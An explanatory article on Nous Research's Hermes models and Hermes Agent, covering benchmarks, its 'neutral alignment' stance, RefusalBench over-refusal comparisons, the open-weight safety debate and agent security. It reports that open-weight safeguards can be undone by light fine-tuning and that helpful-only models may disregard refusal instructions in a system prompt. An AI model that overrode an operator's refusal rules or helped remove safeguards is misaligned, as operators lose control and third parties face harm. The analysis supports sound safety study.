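| Test | What it asks for | Hermes 4 405B | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | competition mathematics | 81.9 | 86.5 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 70.6 | 78.1 | 69.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 61.4 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
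| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 25.8 | 22.0 | 10.4 |
| IFEval | instructions a program can check | 81.5 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| RewardBench | judging other models' answers | 73.0 | 70.1 | 74.2 |

R1 scored higher than Hermes 4 on fifteen of the eighteen tests. But on AIME'24, Hermes 4 came within five points of R1-0528, R1's May update, a good result for a much smaller company. Without reasoning, Hermes 4 scored only 11.4 on AIME'24. Some of the reasoning in its training data came from R1 and R1-0528.

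Nous's general comparisons of Hermes 4 cover only open-weight models, although VentureBeat wrote in its headline that the model outperforms ChatGPT. OpenAI's closed models appear only in a test of how often models refuse requests. Nous published every answer the models gave during testing, which makes its scores unusually easy to check. Sam Paech, who had no part in making the models, verified the 405B model's results on three tests of writing and emotional understanding.

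### The case against refusals

Nous calls its approach neutral alignment, which means training a model to follow its user and system prompt without adding its own moral judgements. Quesnelle describes it as letting the user, rather than the company, decide the model's values and personality, according to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of an interview with him.

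Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang explain their reasoning in the Hermes 3 report. "Large language models have very limited direct agency," they write. A model produces text, and it can act on the world only through the software that people build around it. They write that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," and conclude that guardrails belong in the surrounding software, because building them into the model closes off whole lines of thought in advance.

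For example, a company running a homework service for children could filter the questions and answers, write a strict system prompt and give the model no access to the web. A novelist could run the same model without these limits and have it write a convincing murderer. If the model itself refused to discuss murder, it would hinder the novelist and add little to the protection the service already gave the children.

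The argument is weaker when the harm comes from the text itself, because a person can follow dangerous instructions whether or not the model has agency. The premise that models lack agency also becomes less reassuring as developers give them more tools, and Teknium and colleagues were training Hermes 3 to plan and use tools.

The models depend heavily on the system prompt. With an empty one, Hermes 3 405B may not act as an assistant at all. When asked who it is, it plays a frightened person with no memory. In the launch post, *Freedom at the Frontier*, Nous Research invited users to investigate, and they found that the smaller models did this too, but less often. A likely explanation is that the training data had so much role-play that the model needs to be told which part to play.

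For Hermes 4, the team tried changing the label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me". With a suitable system prompt, the model then often spoke as an equal, with fewer disclaimers. The team based this on a handful of sample conversations and gave no counts.

The Hermes models' willingness to do what users asked evidently did not ensure that they got the details right. Nous trained Hermes 3 to follow instructions "exactly", yet it scored below Llama 3.1 Instruct on the IFEval benchmark at all three sizes, with the 8B model scoring 62 to Llama's 80. Hermes 4 trailed R1 by 8.5 points even after training on the kinds of rule that IFEval uses.

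### RefusalBench

To measure a model's willingness to answer, Teknium and colleagues on the Hermes 4 team wrote their own test, with 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The model earns credit for answering in all but three categories, where it earns credit for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

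| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |

The lead over Grok 4 is about ten prompts, so a different selection could have reversed it, but the gap to GPT-5 is far too large for that. Hermes 4 complied more with reasoning than without it at every size, and the 14B model scored highest of the three, at 74.3. The largest model still earned less than 60% of the available credit, so removing refusals from the training data did not remove them from the model. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* card reports a score of 74.6 for Hermes 4.3, a later model.

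The card labels these figures as the percentage of questions answered, which is slightly wrong because refusals in the three protected categories also earn points. A model that refused every question would still score above zero.

RefusalBench measures whether a model complies but not whether its answer is harmful, so a high score could come from safe or unsafe replies. If a prompt asks how a particular poison works, a model that explains the symptoms and why doctors need to act fast gets the same full credit as one that gives a recipe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) handles this better because its judge sorts replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

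Independent evidence on harm is limited. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examines what several models produced after letting a harmful request through. By a strict standard, 59 to 77% of the outputs from Hermes 3, Granite, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen2.5-7B were harmful. Hermes 3 was therefore in the same range as models from companies that don't advertise a lack of refusals. The figures cover only requests that got through, so they don't show whether Hermes 3 refused fewer harmful requests than the others.

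### The safety objection and Nous's reply

The main objection to Nous's position is that nobody has to build the outer guardrails. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit it, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this to that copy. The homework service would add filters, but someone seeking help with a crime would run the model without them.

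Refusals trained into a model's weights are still there when someone downloads it, but they don't offer much protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, describes safeguards for open-weight models that people can undo by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Nous therefore gives up little protection against determined and skilled people by leaving refusals out. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Those users would meet fewer refusals in Hermes than in an ordinary open model. How much harm this adds depends on how many of them would do something dangerous with the answers, which RefusalBench doesn't measure.

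The 2025 update reports better results from removing harmful topics from a base model's data before training. Nous could not have done this for Hermes 3 or 4 because Meta and Alibaba had trained the base models.

Nous answered the objection in Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an undated essay that seems to come from late 2024. It makes three main points:

- Tools are neutral, and dangerous information is already in search engines and books.
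- Closed systems leak too. The essay cites breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic and the leak of a Mistral model.
- Researchers need access to the weights to test how models handle dangerous prompts. Otherwise two or three companies decide how much safety work anyone can do.

The first point holds for facts that anyone can look up, but it applies less well to a model that can adapt the information to someone's situation and correct their mistakes, which a book can't do. The second point is weak because only Mistral's case involved a leaked model. OpenAI's breach was of a messaging system, and Anthropic's was a data leak that affected customers. An occasional leak is also very different from offering every model for download.

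The point about research is the strongest, and people outside Nous support it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues against releasing the weights of the most powerful models, but counts independent auditing and reproducible research among the benefits of open weights. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of models trained not to refuse, says they are important for some safety work.

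The same study raises a problem for neutral alignment. A model trained not to refuse may still comply when its system prompt tells it to refuse. If Hermes did this, the homework service's strict system prompt would fail, and the company would have to rely on its filters. Nous could test this by rerunning RefusalBench with a system prompt that forbids the harmful requests and counting how often Hermes refuses them. The published RefusalBench scores don't include such a run.

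## Hermes Agent and the growth of the company, 2025 to 2026

Nous became a company in 2023, the year the first Hermes models came out. Its legal name is Nous Research, Inc. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) names four founders: Quesnelle, Malhotra, Teknium and Shivani Mitra. Quesnelle, formerly chief executive, was chief technology officer by June 2026, and Dillon Rolnick was chief executive by October. Teknium ran post-training, and Malhotra often spoke for the company in public.

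Investors soon replaced sponsors and grants as the company's source of funding. CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round* dates the first round to 10 January 2024 and lists Distributed Global and OSS Capital as the lead investors. Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive, which had sponsored OpenHermes 2.5, also invested. The seed rounds totaled about $20 million, according to *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025).

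In April 2025 Nous raised a further $50 million in its Series A round, almost entirely from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. An unnamed source told Schwartz that the deal gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency that a project issues, and a token valuation is usually the price of one token multiplied by the total number planned. At that valuation, $50 million would buy 5% of the tokens. But Nous had no token yet, and Malhotra said the company was still deciding whether to create one or use the existing currency of Solana, a public blockchain. Because the $1 billion was based on tokens that might never exist, it can't be compared directly with the value of a company's shares.

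### Psyche and Hermes 4.3

Nous wanted the blockchain for Psyche, a network it released on 14 May 2025 for training models on computers in different places. When many computers train one model, each calculates from its own examples how the parameters should change, and they normally combine these changes at every step. Data centres have fast cables for this. For a model with 36 billion parameters, a full set of changes is about 72 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take almost ten minutes to send over a one-gigabit internet connection.

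Psyche uses a Nous method called DisTrO, which reduces the data transfer "by several orders of magnitude", according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. A thousandfold reduction would cut the ten minutes to less than a second. Solana keeps the shared record of training progress, while the changes travel directly between the machines.

Malhotra expected cryptocurrency payments to attract people with idle processors, and the blockchain to deter anyone from sabotaging the model by sending back bad data. Schwartz thought it an open question whether Nous could fully prevent such sabotage. Nous put off the problem by screening the providers of computing power on its test network, which it planned to open to everyone later, as it explained in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*.

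The first large test was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter base model. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called its training the largest distributed pre-training run ever and said the company would now concentrate on making useful models.

Hermes 4.3 was the first Hermes model that Nous post-trained entirely on Psyche. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how the team trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once in the ordinary centralised way. The Psyche run used 24 nodes and processed 144,000 tokens a second, and Nous reported that communication between the nodes did not slow training. The Psyche version also scored higher on a set of tests. With only one run of each, the difference could be chance, but the result is decent evidence that training on Psyche does not make a model worse. The nodes were in data centres, so the test does not show whether strangers'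 spare machines would work as well.

Nous calls Hermes 4.3 roughly equivalent to Hermes 4 70B at half the size. It built Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which came out about a year after Llama 3.1, the base of the 70B model. Nous also doubled the size of the training run. The better base probably explains much of the gain, as better bases did for earlier Hermes models.

### How Hermes Agent works

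Nous released Hermes Agent on 25 February 2026, weeks after a similar program called OpenClaw had become hugely popular. It is an agent, not a model. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* gives a detailed account of how it works. Suppose that someone asks it on Telegram to compare Friday's trains to Boston:

1. The program builds a prompt from the message, the conversation so far, its instructions, its tools and skills, and what it has saved about the user. If the prompt is too long, it has the model summarise the older messages.
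2. It sends the prompt to a language model, which either answers or asks for a tool, in this case a web search.
3. The program runs the search and gives the model the results. The model may ask for another tool, such as a script to sort the trains by price. This repeats until the model writes an answer, which arrives in Telegram.
4. If the user mentions never travelling before nine, the agent can save that. It keeps one memory file for the user's preferences and another for workflows and lessons, and includes both in later prompts. It can also search old conversations.
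5. After a long job, or one in which it had to fix an error, the agent can write a skill, which is a text file of instructions for doing the same kind of task again. A background process archives skills that have gone unused for more than 90 days and merges similar ones.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the same pattern as the function calling that Nous trained Hermes 2 Pro to do in 2024. Nous is referring to steps 4 and 5 when it advertises an agent that gets more capable the longer it runs. The agent collects notes, which its owner can open and correct, but the model's parameters don't change.

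Hermes Agent works with about 20 messaging services, and Nous also sells a hosted version for $20 to $200 a month. Users choose the model, and many never need one of the Hermes models. The agent can run Alibaba's Qwen on a home computer or call OpenAI's models over the internet. A good result for Hermes Agent running Claude is therefore not evidence about the quality of Hermes 4. According to TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026), Rolnick did see a connection between the agent and Nous's model work, because Nous would learn what the agent's users needed and then fine-tune open models to match.

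### Teknium's new role

Teknium's most recent recorded title, from Teknium's X profile in June 2026, is co-founder and lead engineer of Hermes Agent. A page of personal notes titled *Teknium*, from about May, still gives the title as "Head of Post-Training". But it lists the Hermes models only up to Hermes 3, so it was probably out of date and is weak evidence of when the title changed.

Teknium was already doing the new job before June. Exceeds AI, a service that analyses programmers' contributions, credits Teknium with 319 features and 574 bug fixes over two months, or about fifteen a day. An automated count may treat very small changes as features, but one person could hardly have written all this by hand.

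According to TWiT's summary, *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out?*, Quesnelle said on a podcast that the agent's lead developer did not come from a traditional programming background, and that Hermes had helped teach the developer and written large parts of its own code. The summary does not name the developer, but Teknium holds that role.

AI-written code also came up in a dispute in April 2026, when a small Chinese team, EvoMap, accused Nous of copying the structure of Evolver, a program EvoMap had released on 1 February. *China's EvoMap Changes AI Agent's License After Accusing Nous Research* (Liu, 2026) reports EvoMap's claims that the ten steps of the two programs' main loops matched one for one and that Nous had systematically replaced twelve groups of terms without giving credit. Nous replied on social media, "We are the pioneers. Delete your account," then deleted the post. Teknium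 wrote that he had "literally never heard of this person, their project," or anything else they were doing.

Fan Maowei, an EvoMap engineer, suggested that both sides could be telling the truth, because an AI coding tool might have reproduced Evolver's design under new names without the developer noticing. That is possible, but similar structure is weak evidence of copying, because most such agents work in much the same way. Nous's deleted reply didn't address the specific claims. Evolver's original licence allowed reuse with attribution, so the argument was mainly about credit. EvoMap responded by adopting a stricter licence and making its core code hard to read.

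### Independent tests

Researchers have tested Hermes Agent as a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long practical tasks, it was the best harness for three of four models. One of them, MiMo V2 Pro, scored 18 points differently with Hermes Agent than with Anthropic's Claude Code. On research tasks, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found no such advantage over mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program. These are the success rates for the four models that ran in both:

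| Model | Hermes Agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 58.1% | 56.8% |

Hermes Agent's results are better against OpenClaw. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran both agents with the same six models in two trials, each with a different limit on how many answers they could submit. Hermes Agent completed more tasks in all twelve comparisons, though in four of them it led by only one task. Its average lead was 2.4 percentage points in the first trial and 5.6 in the second, where it also used 1.9 times as many tokens and cost 1.7 times as much. These figures are consistent with users' complaints about its high token use, but they don't show that it is wasteful, because some of the extra tokens went towards getting further through the tasks.

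The evidence is mixed on memory and skills, the features Nous promotes most. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compared Hermes Agent running on MiniMax M2.7 with and without its saved material. The saved material raised the overall score by 0.13, to 0.66, and the gain varied by about 0.04 across three runs.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) found no measurable benefit or harm when the agent met the same tasks again. The agent loaded a skill on at least 174 of the 175 repeats, so a failure to retrieve skills doesn't explain the result. Most of its skills held only general advice. At the lowest effort setting, it retrieved notes naming the exact task on 46 repeats and solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the rest. The notes may not have caused the failures, since the agent could have written more of them about hard tasks. But at that setting it ran code 2.7 times per task with its memory and 15.4 times without,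 so it seems to have followed its own advice when it should have been trying things out.

Both findings could be right, because saving a fact about a user is easier than working out a good method and writing it down. In *PAST-Bench*, saved material raised the score of one modified version of Hermes Agent by 0.30 on memory tasks but lowered it by 0.02 on procedural ones. The underlying model matters too. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where agents managed an online shop, Hermes Agent wrote its own skill for the job in 17 of 24 runs. It did so in every run with GPT-5.6 Sol and in none with Claude Opus 4.8. The best skills contained rules revised based on evidence, while the worst consisted of duplicated notes.

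### Security

An agent that runs commands and reads text from strangers can do serious damage if someone tricks it. The stack.watch page *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent* lists 41 vulnerabilities published in 2026, with an average severity of 6.1 out of 10. The number partly reflects the agent's popularity, because people look harder for flaws in widely used software.

One reported flaw is more worrying because of how Nous handled it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9366* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a weakness in the part of Hermes Agent that scans text for the prompt. It records that Nous did not respond when someone contacted the company early about the flaw. Nous advertises quarantine and audit systems for skills that users install from outside, but these address a different risk. Teknium and colleagues had wanted guardrails to go in the software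 surrounding a model. Hermes Agent is that kind of software, so its flaws matter more when the model inside it rarely refuses.

### Adoption and the Series B

On 7 October 2026, Nous announced a $90 million Series B round from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung, Robot Ventures and Union Square Ventures. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports that the Wall Street Journal valued the company at $1.5 billion, while Nous gave no figure. The money is for Hermes for Businesses, a version meant to let companies choose their models and keep their use of AI private.

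The agent's popularity was the main attraction. According to 茄子 (2026), in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, it had overtaken OpenClaw by 9 May in daily token use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Yet Amplifying's *Nous Research*, from August, found no detectable public code output from it, perhaps because people use it for private tasks or because it doesn't label its work. The figures measure quite different things:

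| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | GitHub stars | over 85,000 | Liu |
| 9 May | tokens in one day on OpenRouter | 271 billion | 茄子 |
| June | downloads of the desktop apps | over 1.5 million | TWiT |
| 14 July | GitHub stars | about 214,000 | The Block |
| August | GitHub stars | 248,957 | Amplifying |
| 7 October | downloads since February | over 22 million | the Journal, in Dina |
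| 7 October | clones since February | over 24 million | Nous, in Dina |

A star only shows that someone bookmarked the project. A clone is a copy of the source code, and the agent's install command makes one automatically. Someone who installs the agent on a laptop and a server is counted twice, and an automated system that downloads a fresh copy for every test can be counted hundreds of times. A person who gives up after ten minutes counts as much as a daily user. The number of users is therefore probably far below 22 million.

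Token counts are a better sign of use, but they are higher for an agent that needs more tokens per job. If Hermes Agent uses nearly twice as many per job as OpenClaw, it could lead the ranking with fewer users. Nous also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all tokens used worldwide, but outsiders can't easily check this.

In the autumn, Nous used the agent to reduce the agent's own code. According to the *Nous Blog*, 1,393 subagents, helper copies that each took part of the job, worked for about nineteen hours and cut the program's Python code, excluding tests, by 34.4%. The work cost roughly $19,300. Nous estimated that people would have charged between $150,000 and $1.8 million, a range too wide to give a reliable figure for the saving.

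Nous also continued to post-train models. By late November it had trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. This is hard to reconcile with neutral alignment, which was supposed to leave a model's values to its user. Choosing which values to train into the model is a moral judgement by the developer, even though Nous could argue that it was only correcting a slant from the original Chinese training.
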